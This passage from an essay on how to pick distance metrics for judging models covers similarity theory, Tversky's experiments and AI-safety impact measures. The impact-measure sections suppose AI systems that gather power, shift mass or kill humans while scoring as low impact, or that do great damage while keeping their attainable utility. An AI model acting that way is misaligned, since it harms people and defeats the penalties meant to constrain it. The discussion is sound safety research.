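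This is strong evidence for testing models by intervening on them, but much weaker evidence about which distance to use. Méloux and colleagues don't specify a distance in their measure, and give squared error, Jensen–Shannon and Kullback–Leibler as examples. All three failed some of the six tests when applied to passive observations, so the interventions seem to have mattered more than the distance. But these tests only separate valid abstractions from broken ones, and any distance that is zero only for perfect agreement should be able to do that with enough interventions. The distance matters more when choosing between two imperfect models.

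For example, one fault in the microprocessor leaves the top bit of its main register stuck at 0, so a stored number can be 128 too low. Squared error counts this 16,384 times as heavily as the error of 1 that a fault in the lowest bit would cause. The Jensen–Shannon distance counts the two errors equally. A programmer who uses the register for arithmetic might prefer squared error, but one who uses the lowest bit as an on/off switch would not.

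Méloux and colleagues also average the error over interventions, whereas Beckers and colleagues take the worst case. Méloux and colleagues expect a good measure to score valid abstractions at most 0.10 and invalid ones at least 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that is completely wrong about one intervention in twenty and right about the rest has an average error of 0.05, so it would count as valid, but its worst-case error is 1. If that one intervention is a power station's emergency shutdown, most people would want the worst-case rule, or at least a much larger weight on the shutdown.

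The test of omitted variables checks part of what earlier measures assumed, although at most two of the ten main systems have any omitted variables to disturb. It can show that something the modeller left out affects the outcomes the modeller kept, but not that the omitted thing matters in its own right. If a hospital's simple model predicts survival and leaves out pain, and pain has no effect on survival, the model passes the test however much pain the patients are in.

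## Can two outcomes be alike without anyone deciding what counts?

A researcher who gives gender nine times the weight of height has made a choice, but some likenesses don't seem to depend on anyone's choice. Two ducklings are more alike than a duckling and a swan, and someone who disagreed would seem to be making a mistake rather than expressing a preference. If likeness is a fact of this kind, a ground metric could simply record it. The obvious way to measure likeness is to count the properties two things share.

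### Every pair shares the same number of properties

Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that this count is the same for every pair of different things. He called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, calls this conclusion "barely believable" and asks which assumption we should give up.

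In the proof, a property is the class of things that have it, and every class counts as a property. Given n things, a class that contains two of them, x and y, can either include or exclude each of the other n − 2. So x and y belong together to exactly 2^(n−2) classes, whichever two things they are. By the same reasoning, 2^(n−2) classes contain x but not y, and 2^(n−2) contain y but not x.

In the bedroom example, the person is asleep in outcome A, dead in the same posture in B, and asleep in a repainted room in C. With n = 3, there are seven non-empty classes: {A}, {B}, {C}, {A,B}, {A,C}, {B,C} and {A,B,C}. Each pair of outcomes shares two of them, the class of just that pair and the class of all three. The class {A,C} contains the outcomes in which the person is alive, {A,B} those in which the walls have their old colour, and {B,C} those in which the person is dead or the walls are repainted.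 People wouldn't normally call two outcomes alike because they share that last property, but if it counts as much as being alive does, B is as similar to C as A is.

In *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), the French translation of a 1972 essay, Goodman uses the same count to argue that we can't measure similarity by the number of shared properties. He adds that if there are infinitely many things, any two of them share infinitely many properties, so these numbers are all equal.

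Blumson's version counts descriptions, which we can combine with "and", "or" and "not", and doesn't assume that every class is a property. A throw of a die has six most specific descriptions, from "lands one" to "lands six", and every other description amounts to some of these joined by "or". A 2 and a 4 have 16 descriptions in common, including "lands on an even number". A 2 and a 5 also have 16 in common, including "lands two or five".

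All pairs remain equally alike even if sharing a small class, such as swans, counts for more than sharing a large one, such as things that weigh less than a mountain. This is because any two things share the same number of classes of each size.

### The same result for metrics

A similar fact holds for ground metrics. A relabelling is a permutation of the outcomes that moves each outcome x to the place of an outcome π(x), which may be x itself. A metric d is unchanged by the relabelling when d(π(x), π(y)) = d(x, y) for every x and y.

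If every relabelling leaves a metric unchanged, all pairs of different outcomes are the same distance apart. To prove this, take any two such pairs, (a, b) and (p, q). Swapping a with p sends a to p and b to some outcome b′ other than p. Then swapping b′ with q sends b′ to q and leaves p fixed, since neither b′ nor q is p. Together, the two swaps form a relabelling that takes a to p and b to q, so d(p,q) = d(a,b).

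The metric is therefore a multiple of the discrete metric. (A pseudometric could also put every pair at distance zero.) The proof uses only two swaps, so it also works for infinitely many outcomes. The same argument explains Watanabe's theorem. Relabelling the things only rearranges the list of all classes, so every pair must share the same number of classes.

Requiring a metric to be unchanged by every relabelling is severe, because such a metric must ignore everything about the outcomes except whether they are different. A thermometer scale fails this requirement because it puts 10°C closer to 11°C than to 30°C, so swapping 11 and 30 changes the distances. Adding a degree to every temperature leaves the distances unchanged, however, so anyone looking for a metric that favours no one's values has to ask which relabellings matter. The theorem shows that any metric other than a multiple of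 the discrete one treats some differences as larger than others, but not that anyone's values made them larger.

### The weights inside a metric

In *Two Conceptions of Similarity*, Blumson (2018) points out that the number of properties that exactly one of two things has is a distance between them. If every class of outcomes counts equally as a property, this distance is the same for any two distinct outcomes, as the relabelling theorem requires. If each distinction between outcomes instead has its own weight, the distance between two outcomes can be defined as the total weight of the distinctions that separate them.

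Three outcomes allow three distinctions, each separating one outcome from the other two. For example, the weight of the distinction that separates B is (d(A,B) + d(B,C) − d(A,C))/2. The triangle inequality ensures that this weight is never negative. We can therefore calculate the weights behind the two bedroom metrics.

| Distinction | Outcome it separates | Weight in the pixel metric | Weight in the semantic metric |
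| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alive or dead | B | 0.015 | 0.775 |
| Old or new paint | C | 0.595 | 0.075 |
| Alive with old paint, or not | A | 0.005 | 0.025 |

Both metrics make all three distinctions. The pixel metric gives paint about 40 times the weight of death, and the semantic metric gives death about ten times the weight of paint. Equal weights would give a multiple of the discrete metric. (With five or more outcomes, some metrics don't fit any set of weights.)

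### Removing the strange properties

Perhaps the trouble comes from counting "dead or repainted" as a property. Many philosophers hold a "sparse" view, on which only some descriptions correspond to real properties. Blumson tests several versions of this view and finds that each fails in one of two ways.

Some versions keep too many descriptions. One counts only properties that something actually has, which rules out travelling faster than light. This removes many descriptions, but none that two existing things share, so every pair still shares as many as before. Another version counts only the most specific descriptions, which leaves too few, because two different things never share one and all pairs are then equally unlike.

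In an influential theory, David Armstrong tries to stay between these extremes. He accepts "red and square" as a property if red and square are properties and something is both, but he rejects properties formed with "or" or "not". Blumson, following John Bacon, shows that this leaves each thing with only one property. If a thing is red and square, and both are properties, then "red and square" is a property too. But being red is logically the same as being either red or both red and square. That makes red an "or" property, which Armstrong rejects, unless "red" and "red and square" are the same property. The same argument applies to square, so red and square would have to be the same property.

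Blumson doesn't claim that every sparse view fails, and in the bedroom example it is easy to remove just the strange class. But that leaves A and C alike in that the person is alive, and A and B alike in the colour of the walls. If each property counts once, the sleeper (A) is as similar to the dead person (B) as to the sleeper in the repainted room (C). To get any other answer, we need to say how much more being alive counts than the colour of the walls.

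### Where the weights could come from

Goodman considers weighting shared properties by their importance, but objects that importance depends on context and interests. At an airport, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passenger about where it is going.

Suppose the first suitcase is black, heavy and bound for Oslo, the second is black, light and bound for Lima, and the third is red, heavy and bound for Lima. The bystander would group the first two by colour, the pilot would group the first and third by weight, and the passenger would group the last two by destination. Each pair shares exactly one of these properties, so if all three count equally, all pairs are equally alike.

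On this view, the weights always come from someone's interests, though those interests need not be moral values or even preferences about the suitcases. The bystander may notice colour only because it is easy to see.

The philosopher David Lewis, by contrast, held that some properties are more natural than others, whatever anyone is interested in, and that sharing these natural properties "makes for qualitative similarity". The clearest examples come from physics, such as the mass and charge of particles. If Lewis is right, a metric could be correct or incorrect about how alike two outcomes are, regardless of anyone's interests.

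Blumson's own proposal works with either answer. It gives each property a weight between 0 and 1, equal to 1 minus its "peculiarity". A property that everything has gets a peculiarity of 1, so its weight is 0. If two properties exclude each other, the peculiarity of having one or the other is at least the sum of their peculiarities. So "red and square" weighs at least as much as "red", which weighs at least as much as "red or square".

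Blumson says "at least" because exact addition would give the wrong results for colours. Suppose red and yellow are equally peculiar, and so are orange and purple. Exact addition would make "red or orange" as peculiar as "yellow or purple", although red and orange things look much more alike than yellow and purple ones.

Blumson compares these rules to the laws of probability, which hold whether probabilities are degrees of belief or objective chances. The comparison is helpful, but it also shows how little the rules determine. In the bedroom example, we could assign a peculiarity of 0.9 each to "alive" and "old paint", and 0 to "dead or repainted" and all three single outcomes. This satisfies every rule, yet it makes B and C the most similar pair. The rules allow us to count being alive for more than paint, but they don't require it.

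### Would natural likeness match what people value?

If objective naturalness exists and we could measure it, it would at least rule out some bizarre metrics. Few people want to stay dry on even-numbered dates and get wet on odd ones, so values tend to follow fairly natural distinctions.

Natural properties are also supposed to be the ones that matter for cause and effect, so outcomes that share them should tend to lead to similar results. That is useful when an outcome is only part of the world, such as the state of a room tonight, and people care about what happens next. If an outcome is a complete history, it has no later results, so this kind of similarity doesn't help.

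But a natural metric could still be a poor guide to what matters. Blumson notes that ordinary objects don't usually resemble each other in their fundamental physical properties. Just after the person in the bedroom dies, nearly every particle in the room is where it would have been if they were only asleep, whereas new paint changes every wall. A metric based on the positions and masses of particles would probably have the same fault as the pixel metric. A defender of naturalness could reply that being alive is also a natural property, at a higher level than physics. They would still need to explain why its natural weight is ten times that of paint rather than a tenth.

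Temperature is one of the most natural everyday quantities, and 1°C is ten times closer to −1°C than 10°C is to 30°C. But for a gardener whose seedlings survive at both 10°C and 30°C and die in a frost, only the smaller difference matters.

People also disagree about what matters, whereas natural weights would be the same for everyone. The walker's largest gap in utility, between free hands and getting wet, is the companion's smallest, and no single metric can rank the pairs both ways. The claim that the companion ought to care more about natural differences would be an ethical one, and the existence of natural properties would not be enough to support it. So even if natural properties determine which outcomes are alike, people still have to decide whether that likeness should govern which errors they accept.

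### Can separate likenesses be added up?

Goodman, Lewis and Blumson disagree about the weights, but some philosophers doubt that overall similarity makes sense at all. Blumson quotes James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny, who call it "hopeless" to classify living things by overall similarity. Blumson also notes that Michael Morreau (*It Simply Does Not Add Up*, 2010) argues against overall comparisons on grounds other than Watanabe's theorem.

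Likenesses in separate respects can fail to combine into an overall likeness. Suppose three forecasters each predict tomorrow's rain, wind and temperature, and we can rank their forecasts on each quantity separately by how close they are to the truth.

| Quantity | Closest | Second | Furthest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Forecast 3 |
| Wind | Forecast 2 | Forecast 3 | Forecast 1 |
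| Temperature | Forecast 3 | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 |

Forecast 1 is closer than forecast 2 on two of the three quantities, forecast 2 is closer than forecast 3 on two, and forecast 3 is closer than forecast 1 on two. If we go by the majority of quantities, no forecast is closest overall. The same thing can happen in elections with three candidates.

A ground metric never produces a cycle like this, because each forecast is a definite distance from the truth. But to calculate that distance, someone has to decide how many millimetres of rain are as bad as a degree of temperature. The rankings in the table don't provide this weighting. The doubt about overall similarity is therefore strongest when we have only rankings, and anyone who answers it with a metric has supplied the weighting themselves.

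### How people judge likeness

People judge overall similarity every day without stating any weights. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) models these judgments by describing each thing as a set of features. The similarity of a to b increases with the features they share and decreases with those that only one of them has, and each feature has a weight that can vary with the context.

In one test, people listed the features of objects such as vehicles, and Tversky used the lists to predict separate judgements of how similar the objects were. A simple count of features gave a correlation of 0.72 with judged similarity. Taking account of how often people mentioned each feature raised it to 0.87. Counting every feature equally did fairly well despite Watanabe's theorem, presumably because people had already chosen which features to list and had left out ones like "is a bus or a toothbrush".

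Tversky also found that similarity and difference are not always opposites. One group of 30 people chose which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and another group of 30 chose which was more different. In the first group, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as the more similar pair, and in the second, 70% chose them as the more different pair. If both groups had used the same distances, the two figures should have added up to about 100%. Across 20 such comparisons, the average total for the better-known pair was 113.5%. Tversky's explanation is that people pay more attention to shared features when they judge similarity and to distinctive ones when they judge difference, and that they know more features of both kinds for familiar countries.

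In Tversky's best-known experiment, two groups of 35 people chose the country most similar to Austria from lists that differed in one country.

| Third option | Sweden | Hungary | Third option's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky's explanation is that countries seem more alike when people group them together. When the list includes Poland, people tend to pair Poland with Hungary and Austria with Sweden. If Norway replaces Poland, they tend to pair Norway with Sweden and Austria with Hungary. Over 20 pairs of lists, changing one country shifted choices by 9 percentage points on average.

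But Norway may have taken votes from Sweden. If everyone who chose Norway would otherwise have chosen Sweden, 40% of the second group preferred Sweden to Hungary. If everyone who chose Poland would otherwise have chosen Hungary, 49% of the first group preferred Sweden to Hungary. The remaining difference of 9 points is about three people in a group of 35.

*Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* (Evers and Lakens, 2014) tested this explanation in four preregistered studies, two with countries and two with drawings of faces. Participants chose the most similar option, as in Tversky's study, and then ranked all the options, which shows whether they have changed their minds about Sweden and Hungary. For countries, choices shifted by 7.8 points among 198 Dutch students and 4.4 points among 201 online workers, while rankings shifted by −1.2 and 1.2 points. One study with faces found a shift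 of 17.5 points in the rankings, but the four studies together gave no clear sign of an effect. The Austria result is therefore weak evidence that the options change how similar people think two countries are.

Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Context effects in similarity judgments* that the effect is hard to find because an opposite effect competes with it. In their first experiment, 210 people chose which of three spirals was closest in size to a target. Two differed from the target by the same amount, one larger and one smaller, and the third varied. When the third spiral was about as good a match as the option on the same side of the target, it drew choices away from that option. When it was clearly a worse match, people chose the option on its side more often than the equally good one on the other side. If the third spiral simply took choices from the option most like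 it, that could explain the first result but not the second. In an experiment with lines, the same pattern appeared when the third line was longer than the target, but not when it was shorter.

### What settles the respects

In *Respects for Similarity* (1993), Medin, Goldstone and Gentner accept Goodman's point that likeness depends on the respects in which we compare things. They argue that comparing things helps determine these respects in a fairly orderly way.

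In their first experiment, 24 students listed what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. Some drawings were ambiguous, such as a comb-like shape that could be seen as having three or four prongs. Each ambiguous drawing appeared beside one of two clear ones, such as a shape with three prongs or one with four. On average, 15.75 students described the ambiguous drawing in a way that matched its neighbour, and 4.86 described it in a way that did not. So the neighbour affected which properties people saw, as well as how much each one counted.

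The order of comparison matters too. When 36 students listed what pairs of things have in common, they were more likely to mention farms when comparing dogs to cows than when comparing cows to dogs. Order also affected similarity ratings in earlier work by Tversky, where people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. No symmetric distance can represent this. The one-way distances described earlier could, but their direction came from a preference, while the direction in these ratings seems to come from China being better known.

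In a third experiment, 63 students rated the similarity of words from 1 to 9. Black and white scored 2.2 on their own, but 4.0 when students compared black with white and red together. The score for black and red rose less, from 4.2 to 4.9. In two of the eight sets of this kind, the order reversed. Students rated sunrise more similar to sunbeam than to sunset when they saw the pairs separately (5.2 against 4.6), but more similar to sunset when they saw all three words (6.4 against 5.7). Students were rating the words rather than choosing between them, so lost votes can't explain the changes. Medin and colleagues' explanation is that seeing black and white alone draws attention to the one way in which they are opposites, while adding red draws attention to what they share.

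Medin and colleagues also reply to Goodman's complaint that the word "similar" becomes redundant once we say in what respect two things are similar. Goodman points out that saying two suitcases are similar in being black only means that both are black. But we usually call things similar because they share many properties at once, and often because we expect them to share others we haven't checked. Someone who learns that an unfamiliar animal is similar to a zebra can guess that it has hooves.

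Decock and Douven defend similarity along the same lines. They argue that similarity can depend on context and still be useful, because each context can have its own precise measure. They also question Goodman's assumption that every class of things is a property, since the context could select the properties that matter. This is a good answer to the charge that similarity is too vague for science, but weights are still needed, and a designer who wants one ground metric still has to choose a context.

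Nobody in these experiments deliberately decided what should count, but the weights still came from the people making the comparison and from what the experimenters showed them. The weights need not reflect what those people value. The students' feelings about black and white presumably didn't change when red appeared. If a designer took 9 minus the rating as the distance, black and white would be 6.8 apart without red and 5.0 apart with it. For someone who cares about the difference between black and white, the utility at stake per unit of distance would be 36% higher with red, only because the experimenters had added a third colour.

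## Is there a useful metric that favours no one's values?

People's judgements of similarity depend on what else they are looking at, so a designer might prefer to take distances from physics, information theory or statistics. To be worth having, such a metric should pass three tests. Neutrality requires that the designer choose it without any information about what anyone prefers. Tolerance requires that it put at least some different outcomes close together, so that a slightly wrong model can count as nearly right. Protection requires that human utilities be Lipschitz in the metric, with a constant small enough to be useful.

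We can compare the constant L across metrics by putting each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and dividing each metric by its largest distance. L is then at least 1 for anyone who has a preference. In the bedroom example, L is 30.5 for the pixel metric and 1.06 for the semantic one.

Tolerance and protection conflict. If a metric puts two outcomes at distance 0.01, anyone who considers one the best possible outcome and the other the worst has an L of at least 100. So no tolerant metric can protect every conceivable agent well. But hardly anyone's best and worst outcomes differ by only a thousandth of a degree, and a metric chosen without knowledge of people's preferences might happen to put outcomes close together only where people don't care about the difference. Whether a given metric does this has to be checked case by case.

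The discrete metric is neutral, and its guarantee holds for everyone with L = 1, but it treats every error, however small, as equally large. If the temperature turns out to be 20.000°C, forecasts of 20.001°C and −40°C are both at distance 1 from the truth. So is a forecast that spreads its probability smoothly between 19 and 21 degrees, because it gives no probability to exactly 20.000. Rounding to whole degrees would make 20.001 correct, but someone would have to choose the rounding.

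### Physical change

Physics offers distances that mention no one's preferences, such as how far each particle has moved. AI safety researchers have examined this idea closely because they want an impact measure, a rule for how much an AI system has changed the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose giving a system the objective

U = u − μR,

where u scores its task, R measures its impact and μ sets how heavily impact counts. R compares the world with the system switched on to the world in which nobody ever switched it on. If R works, a powerful system with a careless goal such as "make paperclips" makes a few more paperclips and otherwise leaves things alone.

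A metric on particle positions eventually becomes nearly as undiscriminating as the discrete metric, because every act, and every failure to act, rearranges particles, and the rearrangement grows with time. Armstrong and Levinstein remark that it matters little if the US president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would have been. Arbital's *Low impact*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers a system penalised by the expected distance between what happens and what would have happened if it had done nothing. Weather is chaotic, so a butterfly's wingbeat eventually moves the molecules of the atmosphere about as much as anything else would. All acts then carry roughly the same penalty, so the penalty stops influencing the choice between them and doesn't discourage the system even from steering lightning.

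Over shorter periods the metric does distinguish between outcomes, but by how much mass they move. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this research, repeats an objection of Armstrong's. Suppose a system works out that it has pushed the Earth slightly off balance, and that this will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets in a billion years. Killing all humans is a trivial change compared with displacing that much mass. If distance is mass multiplied by displacement, moving the Earth (6 × 10²⁴ kg) by one nanometre counts as much as moving the whole of humanity (about 5 × 10¹¹ kg) by 12 km, and a death in bed counts for almost nothing because it moves so little mass.

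One of Armstrong and Levinstein's remedies is to describe the world more coarsely, by millions or billions of quantities. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds that agree on every quantity count as the same. The impact R is the largest change in the probability of any one combination of these quantities' values. The list should be varied enough that no system could gain great power without disturbing something on it.

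That formula, which they offer only as one possibility, can miss large changes because, with so many quantities, each combination may have a tiny probability. If the system shifted all the probability from one set of a million equally likely combinations to an entirely different million, no single combination's probability would change by more than one in a million, so R would be 0.000001. Naiff and Goel's version compares the quantities themselves and takes the expected size of the largest difference. This detects the shift, but someone has to choose weights to put air pressure and share prices on a common scale.

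Armstrong shows in *Low impact versus low side effects* that those weights depend heavily on their purpose. Suppose Venus warms by one degree while a system is looking for a cure for cancer. A designer who wants to avoid harmful side effects gives this variable a low weight, because people would gladly accept a warmer Venus for the cure. A designer who wants to keep the system from becoming powerful gives it an enormous weight, because only an immensely powerful system could heat a planet. Weights that track power don't depend on how anyone feels about Venus, so they come close to neutrality. But if a degree on Venus outweighs anything that happens on Earth, the distance between one person dying and that person living is almost zero, and L is huge for anyone who cares about that person.

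### Length of description

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010), in *Information Distance*, define the distance between two strings as

E(x,y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)}.

The information distance E between two strings is, up to a small correction, the length of the shortest program that turns either string into the other. A black-and-white photograph and its negative differ in every pixel, so they are as far apart as possible under a pixel metric, but people see that they are alike. The instruction to swap black and white is short, so E between them is small.

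Bennett and colleagues call a distance admissible if it is a metric, a computer can approximate it from above, and it doesn't put too many strings close to any one string. The last condition requires that, for each x, the sum of 2^(−D(x,y)) over all other strings y be less than 1. They say that a distance of 1 between all different strings "must be excluded". They prove that, up to an added constant, E is no larger than any admissible distance, so two pictures that are close by any admissible standard are also close under E. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* counts this as a virtue, because minimal distances "make the least commitment" to any specific measure of similarity. This is a good argument that a metric can be neutral without being discrete.

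However, a metric that protects people's values needs distances large enough to cover their utility gaps, and E makes every distance about as small as an admissible distance can be. E puts two outcomes close together if they are alike in one dominant respect, but someone who relies on a model needs it to be right in every respect they care about. The dominant respect can also change from pair to pair, which is why *The Google Similarity Distance* describes E as unsuitable for expressing true similarity.

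Suppose a record of the bedroom has a million bits, and one bit says whether the person is alive. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *The Similarity Metric*, describe a code that turns one string of n bits into another by listing the d positions to flip. Its length is

2 log n + 4 log log n + 2 + d log n

bits, with logarithms to base 2. For one flipped bit in a million, that is about 79 bits, while two unrelated records can be about a million bits apart. On a scale where the largest distance is 1, the sleeper is then at most 0.00008 from death, and L is at least 12,600 for anyone to whom that bit is all-important. More detail makes things worse. With a record of 10¹² bits, the code takes 143 bits and L is about seven billion. (These figures ignore a constant that depends on the programming language.)

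Noise, however, counts in full. If 100,000 of the million bits record random flicker in the camera, the distance between two pictures of the same sleeper taken a second apart is about 100,000 bits, more than a thousand times the distance between sleep and death.

Li and colleagues normalise the distance for the complexity of the things compared, because E would group the bacterium *H. influenzae*, whose genome has about 1.9 million base pairs, with unrelated species of similar genome length rather than with its close relative *E. coli*, which has about 4.8 million. No program can compute the normalised distance, and according to *Information Distance* (2012), none can approach it steadily from one side. But Li and colleagues got good results by using ordinary file compressors in place of the shortest program. They reconstructed a family tree of mammals from genomes, and one of 52 languages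 from translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The method is useful for discovering what things have in common, but it gives no extra weight to the one vital bit, which is still one bit in a million after the division.

By Watanabe's theorem, the differences between these distances must come from unequal weights on properties. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) shows where those weights enter. It treats each property as a program that lists the things that have it, and gives a program of length ℓ the weight e^(−βℓ). If length makes no difference (β = 0), the result is Watanabe's. As β grows, short programs dominate, and in the limit the number of extra bits needed to add y to a class that already contains x is K(y|x), one of the two quantities in E. At β = ln 2, a property that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Distances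 of this kind are neutral, since a preference for short descriptions isn't anyone's moral view, but the reason being alive matters to people isn't that it is quick to describe.

### Scaling by what usually varies

Statisticians often divide each variable by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies in some reference population. This solves the problem of units. The designer needs no information about preferences but must choose the population.

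A yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Suppose one sleeper in 100,000 dies on a given night at home, and people repaint a bedroom once in ten years. The standard deviation is then about 0.0032 for death and 0.0166 for new paint, so a death counts as 316 standard deviations and new paint as 60, which makes death about five times as far away as new paint. In a hospice that repaints its rooms as often but where one patient in ten dies each night, a death counts as only 3.3 standard deviations, so new paint is 18 times as far away as death.

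The method gives a sensible answer for the home population only because death is rarer there than redecorating. It assigns no finite distance to an event that has never happened in the reference population, because that event's standard deviation is zero. A designer may most want a model to get such events right.

### Averaging over every possible set of values

A designer could also try to favour no one by averaging over all possible utility functions with values between 0 and 1. Each outcome's utility is drawn independently and uniformly from that range, and the distance d(x,y) is the average of |u(x) − u(y)|.

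We can find this average by plotting u(x) against u(y) in a unit square. The points where the two differ by more than t fill two triangles in opposite corners. Their combined area, (1 − t)², is the probability of a gap larger than t. Integrating this probability from t = 0 to t = 1 gives an average gap of 1/3.

The distance d is 1/3 for every pair of distinct outcomes, so d is the discrete metric divided by 3. By the relabelling theorem, any way of drawing utilities that treats all outcomes alike, uniform or not, makes all the distances equal. If an average of this kind puts some outcomes closer together than others, the difference comes from the prior, the probability distribution from which the designer draws the utility functions.

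A prior can introduce differences without anyone noticing. Suppose the designer draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each feature of the bedroom and adds up the weights of the features present. Whether the person is alive is one feature, so the average utility gap between sleep and death is 1/2. If wall colour is one feature, the average gap for new paint is also 1/2. But the designer might list each of the four walls separately, or record their colour in finer detail, and either choice could make the average gap for new paint larger than the gap between sleep and death.

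| Number of features that describe the paint | Average gap for death | Average gap for new paint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | About 460 |

For four walls the exact figure is 14/15, and when there are many features the gap grows with the square root of their number. Every weight came from the same distribution, so the designer favoured no feature over any other. The gap comes entirely from the choice of which features to list. If the list included the position of every air molecule, opening a window would count for far more than a death.

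### What is still possible

These metrics all compare what two outcomes contain, while another family compares what can happen afterwards. For a system that can act on its surroundings, the reachability of state z from state x is γ^N, where N is the smallest number of steps from x to z and γ is slightly below 1. If no path exists, reachability is 0. When chance is involved, reachability is the best achievable average of γ^N. An early impact measure tested only whether the system could get back to the baseline, the state it would otherwise have been in. Naiff and Goel explain that this makes all irreversible acts equally bad. Relative reachability instead averages the loss in reachability compared with the baseline over every state z, counting gains as zero. It is a one-way distance like those described earlier, but it is based on what the system can do.

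It does surprisingly well in the bedroom example. We can add a fourth outcome, D, in which the person is dead and the walls are repainted. We assume that repainting the walls, restoring the old colour and killing the person each take one step, that nothing brings the dead back, and that γ is 0.9. The reachabilities are then as follows.

| From | To A (asleep, old paint) | To B (dead, old paint) | To C (asleep, new paint) | To D (dead, new paint) |
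| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.9 |

Going from A to B loses 1 in the first column and 0.9 in the third, for an average loss of 1.9 ÷ 4 = 0.475. Going from A to C loses 0.1 in the first and 0.09 in the second, for an average of 0.0475. Death (B) is therefore exactly ten times as far from A as new paint (C), although nobody has supplied any information about preferences. The relabelling theorem doesn't prevent this, because facts about which outcomes lead to which now distinguish the outcomes.

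But the calculation uses only those facts. If we replace the sleeper with a dried leaf, and death with crushing the leaf, the distance is still 0.475. If we replace new paint with a night of agony from which the person recovers completely, the distance is still 0.0475. A fuller model would include the fact that a living person keeps far more futures open than a leaf does, but a factory may keep more open than a person. Someone must also decide which arrangements of particles count as the same state, since no exact arrangement of the world is likely to recur.

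Attainable utility, proposed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, replaces reachable states with achievable goals. The designer picks a set of reward functions and measures how much an act changes the system's ability to score well on each of them, compared with doing nothing. Naiff and Goel give the formula as

the sum of |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)| ÷ the sum of |Q_i(s,∅)|,

where Q_i(s,a) is the most reward of type i that the system can expect after act a in state s, and ∅ is doing nothing. Gains count as well as losses, so the measure discourages a system from gathering power.

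Turner explains the change in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, arguing that researchers should ask why people find some events important instead of how different two world states are. Losing your keys, being locked in a room, failing a crucial exam and going blind may change few objects, but they change what you can achieve. An event must make some physical difference to matter, but many physical differences don't matter at all. A reader adds the example of a pile of money. It makes little difference whether the money is fifty steps in front of you or behind you. Nor does it matter whether it is on the Moon or at Alpha Centauri, trillions of kilometres apart, because you can't spend it either way.

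This seems right as an account of what makes events important to people. As a metric, though, it is built from one person's values, because the distance between states x and y is |V(x) − V(y)|, where V is the most that person can expect to achieve from each state. Another reader objected that a system would need detailed knowledge of human values to use it, and a third replied that slightly wrong utilities might do less harm in an impact measure than in a system's main goal. Turner answered that the theory describes people's judgements and isn't a design, and that the most promising design would not require a system to learn human values.

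One way to leave human values out is to measure the ability to achieve random goals. If the utilities of the four bedroom outcomes are drawn as before, each between 0 and 1, and a patient agent settles in the best outcome it can reach, then an agent that can reach k outcomes gets an average utility of k/(k + 1). The agent can reach all four outcomes from A or C, for an average of 4/5, but only two from B or D, for an average of 2/3. The average distance from sleep to death is the difference, 2/15, and the distance from old paint to new is zero.

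This measure is neutral without being discrete, which the direct average over utilities did not achieve. But no finite constant L exists for anyone who minds the new paint, or a night of pain that leaves every option open. If outcomes are complete histories of the world, nothing comes afterwards, so every pair is at distance zero. The measure also depends on whose abilities count. Naiff and Goel point out that a powerful enough system could do great damage while keeping its own ability to achieve its goals.

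### Covering more than people care about

A designer might still not need to know people's values exactly. Yudkowsky argues in the Arbital essay that the variables people care about form a complicated category, and a system trained to avoid disturbing only those could easily miss one. A broader category that includes everything people care about, and much that they don't, may have a simpler core. Telling a decorator to leave no marks on the floor is easier than listing the marks the owner would mind. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna makes a similar case in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), where she describes work on side effects as "minimalistic value alignment".

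Let U be the set of human utility functions and V any larger set that contains it. Adding functions to the set never shrinks a distance, so d_V is at least d_U and protects everyone in U with L = 1, even if the designer can't tell which members of V describe real people.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest an impact measure that penalises the largest change in the expected value of any function in a big set. The set should contain more or less everything humans may care about, plus other functions to cover gaps nobody has thought of. Naiff and Goel suggest scoring each act by the larger of two people's impact scores, so that an act has a high impact if it has one for either person. They expect people to agree more about impact than about value. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have said that invading Poland was a big change.

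Strictly speaking, this approach is not neutral. A designer who knows nothing about preferences can be sure that V contains U only if V contains every function, and then d_V is the discrete metric again. But the designer needs only upper limits on people's utility gaps, which may be much easier to find than the utilities themselves. For example, we can be confident that a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree makes almost no difference to anyone, even if we don't know who prefers warm weather.

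When distances are used to judge models, making them larger than necessary mostly creates extra work. In the bedroom, new paint lowers utility by 0.01, so a distance of 0.01 is enough for protection with L = 1. A cautious designer who isn't sure how much people mind paint might set the distance at 0.5. With an error threshold of 0.01, the developer could have accepted a model that always gets the paint wrong, but must now reject any that gets it wrong more than 2% of the time. The developer has to pay for better cameras or more data, and may give up on a model that would have been good enough. If the model would have warned of fatal dangers, people could die because of the delay.

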